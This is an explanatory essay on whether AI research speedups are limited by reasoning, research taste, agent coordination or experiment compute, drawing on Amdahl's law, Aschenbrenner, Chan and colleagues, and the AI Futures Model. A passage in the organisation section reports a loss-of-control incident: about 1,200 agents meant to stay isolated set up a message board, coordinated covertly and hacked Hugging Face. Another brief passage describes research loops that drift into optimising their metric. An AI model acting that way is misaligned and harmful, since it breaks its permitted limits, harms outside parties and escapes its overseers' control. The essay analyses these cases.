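# Whether research-level reasoning or agent coordination limits how fast AI can speed up research

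## What research-level reasoning, agent coordination and a bottleneck are

AI systems could speed up research by each reasoning as well as a good researcher, or by working together in large numbers, as a large organisation does. People who study AI progress disagree about which capability now limits the speedup, whether research needs both, and whether something else, such as the time experiments take, matters more than either.

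A laboratory that has trained a capable AI model can run as many copies of it as its computers have room for. Each running copy is called an instance, and an instance that uses tools over many steps to reach a goal is called an agent. Suppose the laboratory runs 100,000 copies and its research speeds up, but by far less than 100,000 times. The agents may write good code for badly chosen experiments. They may choose experiments well but repeat one another's work, so that their findings never combine into one result. Or the delay may come from something other than thinking. *Could advanced AI accelerate the pace of AI progress* reports interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies about a smaller version of this case. In that version, 30 digital copies with the same skills replace each employee and think 30 times as fast, which makes 900 times as much thinking. The interviewers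 concluded that limited computing power for experiments would probably still hold progress back.

### The steps of research

What the extra copies can contribute depends on what research consists of. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, draws on hour-long interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work. The work they described fell into six areas. The last column of the table below shows the ability each area mainly needs. Execution means carrying out a plan that somebody has already made.

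| Area of work | What it includes | Ability it mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Creating hypotheses | Choosing a direction, planning experiments, setting priorities | Reasoning |
| Designing experiments | Writing a first version of the code, making it efficient, debugging it | Execution, with reasoning for the harder bugs |
| Running experiments | Allocating computing power, scheduling jobs, watching for faults | Execution and coordination |
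| Analysing results | Deciding whether results support the hypothesis, finding causes | Reasoning |
| Communication | Talking with colleagues, writing papers and documentation | Coordination |
| Studying other work | Reading papers and code, attending talks | Reasoning and coordination |

The work that takes the most time differs from the work that decides whether a project succeeds. Six of the eight participants called planning and hypothesis creation extremely important, but these seemed to take little separate time. Engineering and debugging took a lot of time. One participant estimated that an agent able to carry out well-defined experiments would automate 60% of their working time; another estimated that it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project".

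Researchers also do not go through the areas in order. A researcher testing a new design gets an unexpected result, forms a hypothesis about its cause, and runs a smaller experiment to check it, all as part of the first experiment. This makes it hard to hand over execution separately from the other work. One participant told Owen that writing the code yourself, and seeing every decision it involves, is part of doing good research on something new.

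Eight interviews are a small sample for percentages, and the participants' forecasts are now dated. They expected mostly better coding assistants over the following five years, but by May 2026 Anthropic's AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). The division of the work has lasted better than the forecasts, as Anthropic also separates engineering from research. It uses "research" to mean deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out which ideas to try next.

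### Solving a problem, choosing one, and working unsupervised

"Reasoning" is still too broad a term. A system may be good at solving problems it is given but poor at choosing which problems to pose. Working for a long time without supervision is a third ability, which people often take as a sign of the other two.

Anthropic tests the first with each new model. It gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks for a faster version that passes the same correctness checks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster on average. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic set the goal and the measure of success in advance, so the test cannot show whether the model would have picked a worthwhile goal.

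Research taste is the part of reasoning that chooses directions and experiments and learns from them. *TastyBench*, a post about measuring this ability in language models, divides it into strategic taste (choosing which problem to work on) and tactical taste (deciding how to work on it). Tactical taste includes designing experiments that distinguish between hypotheses and interpreting ambiguous results. Taste matters for speed because a well-chosen experiment yields more knowledge from the same computing power. *You can't skip exploration*, an essay on learning through experiment, lists three sources of research output: choosing informative experiments, running more experiments, and drawing more general lessons from each one. A laboratory could improve any one of these without improving the others.

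Some evidence suggests that research taste does not automatically improve with a model's other abilities. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals on which experienced researchers had a clear preference, and asked AI models to pick the better proposal in each pair. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the ranking of the models means little. The gap between these scores and the models' scores on agent tests is more informative, though *TASTE* covers only strategic taste in one field.

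Unsupervised work is usually measured by the length of task a model can complete, counted as the time a skilled person would need rather than the time the agent runs. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) puts this at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, later found at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. Clark points out that much of an AI researcher's work, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, breaks down into pieces of a few hours that are now within reach of models. This claim is about execution, and an agent can keep working for days and still work on the wrong thing. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes automated research loops that run experiments at scale but drift into making small improvements to the metric they are optimising, and stop testing the hypotheses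 behind the experiments. It proposes keeping a record that pairs each prediction with its outcome and that the system cannot alter afterwards.

The obstacles to automation that Owen collected fit these categories fairly well. Participants who spoke of deep reasoning and novelty were describing hard problems. Open-ended planning, where the only instruction is to raise a score from 75% to 80%, requires the agent to choose its own problem. Reliability and the use of long contexts matter for unsupervised work, though reliability affects the other categories too. One participant observed that when an agent tests a method from a paper and reports that it failed, the researcher has to decide whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake.

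### What agent coordination consists of

Agent coordination means dividing work among many agents, allocating people, agents and computing power to the parts, sharing what the agents learn, checking it, and combining it into one result. Human laboratories already do all of this, often by hand. One of Owen's participants kept a large spreadsheet of planned experiments and when each would run.

Each task can fail while the others go well. Even when the work is divided well, two agents may run the same failed experiment because neither had access to the other's notes. Sharing results can spread mistakes as easily as discoveries. As execution gets easier, output grows, but the capacity to check it may not. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude generates it. A hundred changes that each improve a model when tested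 alone may interfere with one another when a team combines them.

People's ability to coordinate seems to be partly separate from their individual intelligence. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* describes a 2010 study in which groups solved visual puzzles, negotiated over limited resources and played checkers against a computer. A group's performance was related more to its members' ability to coordinate than to their average or maximum intelligence. The study is a reason to treat the two capabilities as distinct, but it is weak evidence about how AI agents will behave because it tested human groups on short tasks. The two capabilities also overlap in practice, since somebody who does not understand a problem will divide it badly.

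### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew an older version of the contrast in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that far exceeds human ability. He distinguished three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and improves with more of them or better organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, just as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

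Better research-level reasoning is a step towards the quality form, and better agent coordination is a step towards the collective form. Speed is separate from both but helps each. The 100,000 copies in the laboratory are a collective. According to the guide, a collective needs tasks that can be split into parts and done in parallel, has more communication overhead than a faster mind, and cannot finish any single unit of work as quickly. For example, ten people searching the internet for a fact find it only somewhat faster than one person, whereas one person working at ten times the speed finds it ten times faster. The guide allows a partial exception for groups whose members bring different knowledge and approaches, but adds that a single fast system could vary its approach too.

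Bostrom also thought that any of the three forms could eventually build the others, so they have the same "indirect reach" even though each is directly good at different tasks. If he is right, whether reasoning or coordination is the bottleneck matters mainly for how fast research goes in the meantime and which capability a laboratory should try to improve first.

### Bottlenecks and Amdahl's law

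A bottleneck is the input whose increase would now speed up research most, while increases in the others add little. The standard arithmetic comes from the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, who presented it in 1967 for programs running on computers. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by the factor

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

However large s grows, the factor never exceeds 1/(1 − p). The part that nobody has sped up sets the limit.

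In an invented example, a research project takes 10 days: 2 of judgement, 5 of implementation and 3 of waiting for experiments. An AI that implements instantly cuts the project to 5 days, a speedup of 2 times. If it also makes judgements instantly, only the 3 days of waiting remain, a speedup of about 3.3 times. Instant judgement alone would give a speedup of only 1.25 times. Implementation is the bottleneck at first, because halving it saves the most time. Once implementation takes no time, waiting becomes the bottleneck, because halving it saves a day and a half, while halving judgement saves one day.

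When AI speeds up most research work hundreds of times, even a very small share left at human speed can limit overall progress. The post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) makes this objection to AI 2027, a forecast in which AI eventually speeds up AI research more than a thousandfold. In the comments, its author gave an example with 200 research activities, each at least 0.1% of the workload. If ten of them stay at human speed, they make up at least 1% of the work, and progress can be at most 100 times faster. A commenter answered that the forecast's "superhuman AI researcher" is by definition better than the best humans at all of the work, so no activity stays at human speed. The commenter gave the example of pure mathematics, assuming for simplicity that it needs no experiments. A billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times faster, ought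 to make progress more than 1,000 times faster. The author largely accepted the point about definitions and later, in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, conceded that he had misunderstood parts of the forecast. They still disagreed about computing power for experiments and how far better judgement can make up for a shortage of it.

Amdahl's law alone cannot settle that, because it counts the time judgement takes but ignores how good the judgement is. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* quotes an earlier passage in which the forecasters objected that an AI that chose much better experiments could more than double the pace of progress, even if implementing them took as long as before. In the 10-day project, suppose that four ideas look equally promising and only one works. A team that tries them one after another needs 25 days on average to finish the project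 that succeeds, while a team with perfect taste starts with the right idea and needs 10, even though each step takes just as long. For this reason, the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress, has a separate variable for research taste. The post replies that AI research involves many different activities, and that excellence at one does not always compensate for slowness at another.

### What more agents add

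A laboratory can also coordinate four teams of agents to test the same four ideas at once, one idea per team. It then has its answer in 10 days, as quickly as the team with perfect taste, but it runs four sets of experiments instead of one. More agents can therefore substitute for judgement when there are few ideas to test and each experiment needs little computing power, but they are a poor substitute when each experiment ties up a large share of the laboratory's computers.

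Whether there are four teams or 100,000, they won't finish a 10-day project any sooner unless the project itself can be divided. Suppose the 5 days of implementation can be split into five independent parts. Five agents finish them in 1 day and spend half a day fitting them together, so the project takes 6.5 days and is about 1.5 times as fast. The waiting may also be divisible if the laboratory has the computing power to run its experiments at the same time and no experiment depends on another's result. Models of research growth represent such losses with a single exponent, the parallelization penalty.

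Dependence between projects limits the gain further. If ten projects form a chain, each starting from the result of the one before, the original laboratory needs 100 days to finish them. With instant judgement and implementation, it needs 30, all spent waiting for experiments. Running 100,000 agents instead of ten lets the laboratory pursue many more such chains at once, but the tenth result in each still arrives on day 30.

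## The view that research speeds up only when both capabilities are present

Some of the people who expect the fastest progress think that research needs both abilities. They imagine a laboratory whose AI copies each reason like an expert, and which organises them so well that their separate findings add up. The laboratory then sets them to work on improving AI itself. The argument has five premises:

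1. An AI model becomes as good at research as a human expert.
2. The available computing power can run a very large number of copies of it.
3. A laboratory can organise the copies into a working research institution.
4. The institution builds a better model, which makes its researchers more able or more numerous.
5. Repeating this loop leads to superintelligence.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a detailed version of this view in 2024 in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give a more cautious version in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought. All three also defend parts of the argument elsewhere, so its proponents'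 agreement is less independent than it looks. Pachocki and Clark also work for companies trying to automate AI research.

### An expert-level researcher

Aschenbrenner expects AI to reach expert level because AI researchers do all their work on a computer, so automating it requires no robots. They read papers, think of questions, run experiments, interpret the results and start again. He adds that several major advances were simple, such as adding the input of a network's layer back to its output. Their simplicity is weak evidence, because an idea can be simple to write down and still hard to think of.

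Chan and colleagues point out that AI research has many clear measures of success and that AI companies have unmatched data on how their own researchers work. They cite an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that he became confident in mid-2023, when early results persuaded him that OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Clark also believes AI will take over AI research from end to end, and calls this a reluctant view.

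Everyone who holds this view is forecasting. In November 2026, Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, whereas an expert can run a project for months.

### How many copies a laboratory could run

Aschenbrenner estimated the number of copies from the computing power he expected by 2027, equal to tens of millions of Nvidia A100 chips. He assumed that each chip would cost about $1 an hour. At the price OpenAI then charged for GPT-4 Turbo, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. The chips could therefore produce about a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, that equals roughly 200 million people thinking day and night. Aschenbrenner assumed that half the chips would be used for experiments, which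 left the equivalent of 100 million people.

Chan and colleagues start from OpenAI's existing computing power for running models, which is enough for about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues count as one researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. Allowing for an error of about ten times in either direction, they conclude that one company could run the equivalent of "at least millions" of top researchers.

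| | Aschenbrenner | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Projected for 2027, with half kept for experiments | OpenAI's present capacity for running models |
| Tokens per day | About 12 trillion | About 10 trillion |
| Tokens per eight-hour working day | 48,000 | 500,000 (range 50,000 to 5 million) |
| Equivalent human researchers | About 100 million, working day and night | About 20 million (range 2 to 200 million) |

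The token supplies are almost the same, so the difference comes mainly from how much text a day of research takes. Neither estimate is based on measurements of this for an expert-level model, because no such model exists. Both assume such a model would cost about as much to run as current ones. If it needed 100 times as many tokens as Chan and colleagues suppose, their central estimate would fall to 200,000 researchers. The leading AI companies employ thousands, and Davidson suggests in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that fewer than a hundred top researchers may be behind the biggest innovations.

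A laboratory could also run fewer copies at higher speed. Aschenbrenner cites an estimate that one copy running k² times as fast can replace k³ copies working in parallel. With k = 5, one copy at 25 times the speed replaces 125 copies, though it does only a fifth as much thinking in total. He calculates that a laboratory could run a million copies at about 100 times human speed. This would help with projects whose steps must be done in sequence, and a million researchers should be easier to organise than 100 million.

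### From copies to an institution

Aschenbrenner expects copies to be easier to organise than people. A laboratory can train one automated researcher and duplicate it, instead of training 100 million recruits. The copies can learn from one another's experience and share context, perhaps by reading each other's internal states, and they have no office politics. These are good reasons to expect easy training and fast communication, but they do not explain how to divide an unsolved problem into parts or which copy to believe when two disagree. Aschenbrenner mentions "hiccups in coordinating a giant organization" but expects laboratories to resolve them within a year or so.

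Chan and colleagues also discuss organisation only briefly, noting that extra researchers might duplicate work or struggle to do the most valuable work in parallel. They describe an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation set up a makeshift message board, used it to coordinate, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They use the case to illustrate loss of control, but it also suggests that large groups of agents can share information towards a common goal without anyone designing how they are organised. However, it is easier to check whether a break-in has worked than whether a research finding is correct.

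In *Building AI Research Fleets*, Goldhaber and Hoogland (2025) treat organisation as the harder problem. They argue that factories broke crafts into specialised, repeatable tasks rather than building mechanical craftsmen, and that research institutions would have to change in a similar way. They describe a fleet of specialised agents that prove theorems, review papers, generate hypotheses and run experiments. AI project leads would send human researchers updates and ask them for guidance. Thousands of instances might test slight variations of one approach. Nearly all of these attempts would fail, but Goldhaber and Hoogland accept this waste because it lets the fleet explore many paths at once.

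Goldhaber and Hoogland wrote in January 2025 that there was already an "institutional overhang", meaning that AI models had improved faster than people's ability to organise work around the models' weaknesses. If so, better organisation could speed up research before any model reaches expert level. Their evidence is mostly historical analogy, and the analogy with factories is imperfect because factory owners know what they are making before they divide the work. One commenter on their essay also objected that much automation would take the form of ordinary tools and scripts rather than fleets of agents. Another, who had used AI models in theoretical computer science, found that they had broad vision and good taste but lacked the technical skill to carry an idea through. Better organisation would not remove that limit in the individual model.

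A looser design, an AI "hivemind", needs less reorganisation. AI companies already run many copies of a model to answer requests from people, and other copies could send the requests instead. If 1,000 copies each wrote 100 research reports a day and half of the reports went to other copies, the copies would exchange 50,000 reports a day. They could also discuss how to redesign themselves and the way they communicate. The number of reports is a poor measure of progress, because the copies would still have to work out which were correct and which were worth building on.

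### OpenAI's levels and its multi-agent researcher

OpenAI put reasoning and organisation in a definite order. In July 2024 it showed its staff a scale of five levels for tracking progress in AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward 'Human-Level' Problem Solving* (2024). Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* gives brief definitions:

1. Chatbots converse in ordinary language.
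2. Reasoners solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents take actions.
4. Innovators help to invent things.
5. Organizations do the work of a whole organisation.

OpenAI's leaders told staff that the company was at level 1 of five and close to level 2. The five levels, with reasoning near the start and organisation at the end, could turn out to be separate abilities that arrive in any order, although the word "levels" implies a fixed sequence. People without doctorates run grocery shops, taxi companies and factories, so an AI might do the work of many organisations without inventing anything. It might also invent things before it can work alone for days.

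The last two levels of OpenAI's scale may also go beyond the human level that the scale was meant to track. In Bostrom's terms, a system that outperforms human organisations could be a collective superintelligence, and a system that makes inventions beyond human reach could be a quality superintelligence. Unless OpenAI meant only human-level innovation and organisation, these levels describe the outcome that the combined argument is supposed to establish.

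OpenAI later set dates for automating research. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it plausible that the company would have an intern-level assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. Heaven (2026) reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that the 2028 system would consist of multiple agents and take on problems too large or complex for people. Pachocki told Heaven that OpenAI would eventually "kind of have a whole research lab in a data center", with people still in charge and setting the goals.

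The plan therefore moves from individual ability to organisation. The intern carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and OpenAI says it met this goal on time. The 2028 system would have to break down large problems itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, Pachocki did not think AI could yet design complex systems. Doug Downey, a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI, told Heaven that the success of coding agents drove much of the enthusiasm for automated research, and that it was an open question whether the same approach would work in broader areas of science.

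### Why one ability might not be enough

A single expert-level model would add one researcher to a staff of thousands. It would work quickly and without breaks, but it could not pursue thousands of ideas at once. Aschenbrenner similarly remarks that Einstein alone could not have developed neuroscience and built a semiconductor industry.

Large numbers of weak researchers would make poorer use of the limited computing power available for experiments than excellent ones would. Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine 100 million copies of Alec Radford, an exceptionally productive researcher then at OpenAI, rather than 100 million junior software engineers. Because the copies would have to share this computing power, he accepts that a million times more research effort would not make progress a million times faster. He argues for a speedup of about ten times, because excellent researchers would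 choose more informative experiments, avoid bugs and predict the results of large experiments from small ones. Colleagues at AI laboratories told him that getting experiments right the first time and running only the valuable ones would cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10.

OpenAI gives a related reason in *Research acceleration* (2026), its account of how its researchers use agents. To improve a model, researchers have to design a change, write tests for it, build the software to run those tests at scale, catch bugs and combine the change with others. A failure at any step can hold up the whole process.

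Aschenbrenner also reports a counterargument from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside AI companies produce most of the advances in leading models. Bradbury attributes this to academics' lack of computing power. Aschenbrenner replies that many academics worked on the wrong problems and had no access to the companies' accumulated private knowledge. His reply supports the view that both capabilities are needed, since choosing problems depends on research taste and sharing knowledge depends on coordination. But if academics lack all three, we can't tell from this example which matters most.

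### From a better workforce to superintelligence

Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and the larger workforce then builds better AI systems. They focus on software because a company can use an improved model almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. A rapid acceleration from software alone would be a software intelligence explosion.

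Aschenbrenner thinks automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He estimates that this would make training and running AI about 100,000 times more efficient, a gain comparable to the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He expects a jump of that size from expert-level AI to produce systems vastly smarter than people. His forecast assumes that efficiency gains will raise intelligence above the human level as reliably as they did below it.

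Chan and colleagues list four obstacles to the loop:

- Ideas get harder to find, and additional researchers add less.
- Experiments need computing power, and training needs data.
- Some tasks may resist automation.
- Some processes take a long time however good the researchers are, such as training runs that last three months or more.

They think the loop could overcome the first obstacle if estimates of the returns to research effort are right. They call the evidence on computing power mixed and say they lack direct evidence on how far slow processes would limit progress. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI training company Mechanize, is more doubtful. He told Transformer that automating research effort alone would not bring enormous progress, because AI also needs computing power. Davidson, who takes the loop seriously, called limited computing power the strongest objection to it. The interviews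 in *Could advanced AI accelerate the pace of AI progress* also suggest that computing power would limit progress.

Superintelligent AI might speed up the rest of science less than it sped up AI research. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that physical experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation could all take time, even with systems that are better than people at every intellectual task.

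### Whether research really needs both

The number of copies is the most secure part of the argument because the estimates leave so much room for error and poor organisation. If bad coordination wasted 999 of every 1,000 researchers in the estimate of 20 million, 20,000 would remain, more than the leading companies employ today. This assumes that the wasted copies waste only their own time. If they also used up experiment compute or spread false results, they could slow down the others.

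A shortage of research ability is harder to make up for by adding workers, because testing many poor ideas takes experiment compute that the laboratory may not have. The argument therefore depends more on expert-level reasoning than on excellent organisation. The claim that the workforce will quickly build a much better model is less secure than the claims about either capability, because even an able and well-organised workforce has to wait for experiments and training runs.

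If all five premises are true, the two abilities together are sufficient for superintelligence, given enough computing power, but research could still speed up before both are present. In Aschenbrenner's own timetable, automated engineers with blind spots in other areas make research 1.5 to 2 times as fast. Automated researchers then make it more than 3 times as fast while laboratories are still working out how to coordinate them. The speedup of ten times or more comes in the stage after that.

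Research can need both abilities without either one being a strict bottleneck. For example, a hypothetical laboratory might score 8 for reasoning and 2 for coordination. If research speed is the product of the two scores, the laboratory's speed is 16. Raising reasoning by one point gives 18, and raising coordination by one point gives 24, so coordination deserves attention first, but better reasoning still helps. If speed instead equals the lower score, coordination is a strict bottleneck, because better reasoning adds nothing until coordination improves. Research needs both abilities under either rule, since a laboratory that scores zero for one of them makes no progress.

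The growth model in Chan and colleagues' supplement cannot show which rule is closer to the truth, because it represents all research labour as one quantity. That quantity grows in proportion to software quality, whether better software provides more copies or more capable ones. Chan and colleagues question this simplification, because even a large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. In that case, making each copy more capable would speed up research by more than the model predicts.

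## The view that research judgement is the scarce ingredient

If many mediocre researchers cannot replace one excellent researcher, a laboratory gains more from better judgement than from extra workers. People who hold this view expect AI to make coding easy first, and they argue that research judgement will then limit how fast research advances.

Once agents can write code almost instantly, they can prepare more experiments than the laboratory's computers can run. Adding a thousand more coding agents would then mostly lengthen the queue of experiments, and somebody would still have to decide which ones to run first.

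Judgement may also be harder to automate than coding. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) point out that there is plenty of code to train on and that tests can check it quickly. Checking whether a piece of research contributes much to its field is harder. They give a 15% chance that the first AI to master coding would already match the best human researchers, and a 30% chance that closing the gap would be a scientific problem that might require new training methods.

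### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, makes the fullest version of this argument in its *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of a leading AI company. The model uses the same equations in all three of its stages, but different parts of them matter most in each.

The first stage ends when an automated coder arrives. The model extends the trend in METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete, and adjusts it for changes in computing power, staff and help from AI itself. The forecasters have to guess how long a task an AI must manage before it could replace a whole coding staff. They often revise their dates. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

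In the second stage, AI does the coding while its research taste catches up with that of the best human researcher. How long this takes depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's taste is at the start, and how quickly it improves. In the model, AI replaces human researchers as it surpasses them, and the taste of everyone who remains is averaged. AI taste therefore adds little while it displaces only the weakest researchers, and much more once everyone relies on it. The average probably gives the best people too little weight, because a few of them set the direction for the whole company.

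The third stage begins with a superhuman AI researcher, which makes human researchers unnecessary. From then on, AI improves itself. The next milestone is a superintelligent AI researcher, whose lead over the company's best human researcher is twice that person's lead over the median researcher. Superintelligence requires a similar lead over the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In some simulations the third stage takes months. In others self-improvement slows, and AI reaches superintelligence only after the company has added more computing power.

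### Why taste multiplies progress and coding levels off

The model calculates the speed of research as

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Taste is the value a researcher gets from each experiment, with the median researcher at the company set to 1. Throughput is roughly the number of experiments the company can carry out, and it depends on coding labour and experiment compute:

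throughput = (α·C^ρ + (1 − α)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

C is experiment compute and L is coding labour, both adjusted for diminishing returns. The adjustment for labour is roughly a square root, so 100 times as many coders count as 10 times as many. The exponent ρ is negative, about −0.155, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and throughput levels off at a limit that only more experiment compute can raise.

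In *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) interviewed Eli Lifland, who helped to build the model. Lifland recalled its estimate that unlimited coding labour would make research about 15 times as fast if taste and experiment compute stayed the same. The model's 90% interval for this ceiling runs from 2 to 201 times.

The table below shows what the formula implies for the central estimate and for each end of the interval. Today's coding labour and experiment compute are set to 1, compute is held there, and α is chosen so that throughput approaches the correct ceiling.

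| Coding labour compared with today | Research speed if the ceiling is 2 | If the ceiling is 15 | If the ceiling is 201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 1.2 times | 2.0 times | 3.3 times |
| 10,000 times | 1.4 times | 3.5 times | 8.8 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 1.6 times | 5.2 times | 19 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | 15 times | 201 times |

Doubling taste doubles research effort whatever the ceiling. If the ceiling is 15, doubling taste helps about as much as having 100 times as many coders, which is the main quantitative argument for the importance of judgement. But if the ceiling is 201, having a million times as many coders would make research 19 times faster, far more than a company could gain by raising every median researcher to the level of its best. The ceiling is so uncertain that extra coders might soon stop helping or might help enormously.

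The formula also takes the compute used per experiment as given. Superhuman researchers might learn to run the same experiments with less compute, but the formula could represent this only as better taste. It also has no separate variable for how well agents coordinate, so coordination enters only through the deductions for diminishing returns, which are the same for AI as for people.

### The taste-only singularity

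Better taste could also speed up its own improvement, because an AI with better taste makes faster progress on AI software, and better software produces an AI with better taste. If this loop accelerates without extra computing power or better coding, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last. AI Futures Project calls this a "taste-only singularity".

Whether this happens depends on how two quantities compare. The first, m, measures how quickly taste improves as software gets better. At the model's median setting of 0.248, software that uses computing power ten times as efficiently gives an AI about 1.8 times as much taste (10^0.248). The second, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At its median setting of 0.315, each tenfold gain in software efficiency takes about 2.1 times as much research as the one before (10^0.315).

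Research therefore becomes 1.8 times as fast while the work ahead becomes 2.1 times as large, so the loop slows down. A taste-only singularity requires m to exceed β. The ratio m/β is one way to express the returns to research effort, which other forecasters call r. Here it is about 0.8, below the threshold of 1.

The same two numbers imply that each doubling of research speed takes 2^(β/m − 1), or about 1.2, times as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 12 months, the next two would take about 14 and 17 months. With the median settings behind AI 2027, each doubling took about two-thirds as long as the last, so the doublings would take 12, 8 and 5 months. AI Futures Project attributes most of this difference to a lower estimate of how quickly AI improves at research taste.

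The uncertainty is again large. Successive doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in AI 2027. A simulation without a taste-only singularity can still reach superintelligence quickly, because the company keeps adding computing power and AI keeps getting somewhat better at coding.

### Which numbers rest on measurement

AI Futures Project acknowledges that data support only some of the model's settings and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The settings that matter most for the argument about taste differ greatly in what they are based on.

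| Setting | Median value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup from unlimited coding labour | About 15 times | Judgement about a situation that nobody has observed |
| Taste of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, compared with the median | 3.7 times | Mostly surveys of researchers' opinions |
| Rate at which AI taste improves | With the row above, gives m = 0.248 | The speed at which AI passed through the human range at other skills |
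| Rate at which ideas get harder to find | β = 0.315 | Fitted to the past course of AI progress |
| Length of coding task that marks an automated coder | Varies by forecaster | Guess |

The value of β has the firmest basis, though it depends on the assumption that past rates of diminishing returns will continue when AI does the research. The rate at which AI taste improves has the least support. Lifland told Filan that this rate was the most important unknown for a fast intelligence explosion and that nobody had studied it publicly. Tests such as *TASTE* measure how good a few models are at one kind of judgement, but they would have to cover many generations of models to show how fast it improves.

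The model also extrapolates taste beyond the human range, assuming that it rises by a constant factor for each standard deviation of human ability. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile is 3.1 standard deviations above the median and is assigned 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. A superintelligent AI researcher is defined as being about three times as far above the median, which would give it 3.7³, or roughly 50, times the median researcher's taste before the model applies its upper limit. In a survey with 12 responses, the factor looked fairly constant between the median researcher and the best, but no survey of people can show whether it stays constant at three times that distance.

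When the model is run with Lifland's settings, AI goes from automated coder to superintelligence within one year in 26% of simulations and within three years in 43%. Lifland raised these figures to 30% and 60% for his own odds, partly because AI might also automate the design and production of hardware, which the model leaves out, and partly because a company with vast amounts of labour could move to kinds of research that need less experiment compute.

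The second reason weakens the case for judgement as the scarce ingredient, because it means that plentiful labour can partly make up for the shortage of compute. Kokotajlo similarly adjusted towards faster progress, although he trusted the model less on the speed of self-improvement than on dates. A later revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), made very fast takeoffs less likely by taking into account that a company must train a new model before it benefits from better software. It also made the forecasts conditional on companies going as fast as the technology allows.

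### The multipliers in AI 2027

In the earlier forecast for AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave each milestone a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with that AI's help than with people alone. They chose 5 for a superhuman coder, 25 for a superhuman AI researcher, 250 for a superintelligent AI researcher and 2,000 for superintelligence. The first two milestones were harder to reach than their counterparts in the newer model. They required a company to be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 agents for every human researcher, each working 30 times as fast as the company's best person.

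Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that 5% of a leading company's computing power in 2027 would run about 200,000 copies of an AI researcher. There would presumably be about as many superhuman coders. They expected these coders to make coding about 100 times as fast but research only 5 times as fast. The company would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next, and the coders would not speed these up much.

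The gains would come mostly from using experiment compute better:

- The company could give all its experiment compute to its most valuable project for a while, because the next experiment would be ready soon after the last one finished (1.5 to 3 times as fast).
- Teams could run smaller experiments and favour research that needs less compute (1.2 to 2 times).
- Agents could catch bugs in advance and stop experiments once the outcome was clear (1.2 to 2 times).
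- Each experiment could test more variables or rule out more alternative explanations (1.1 to 1.5 times).

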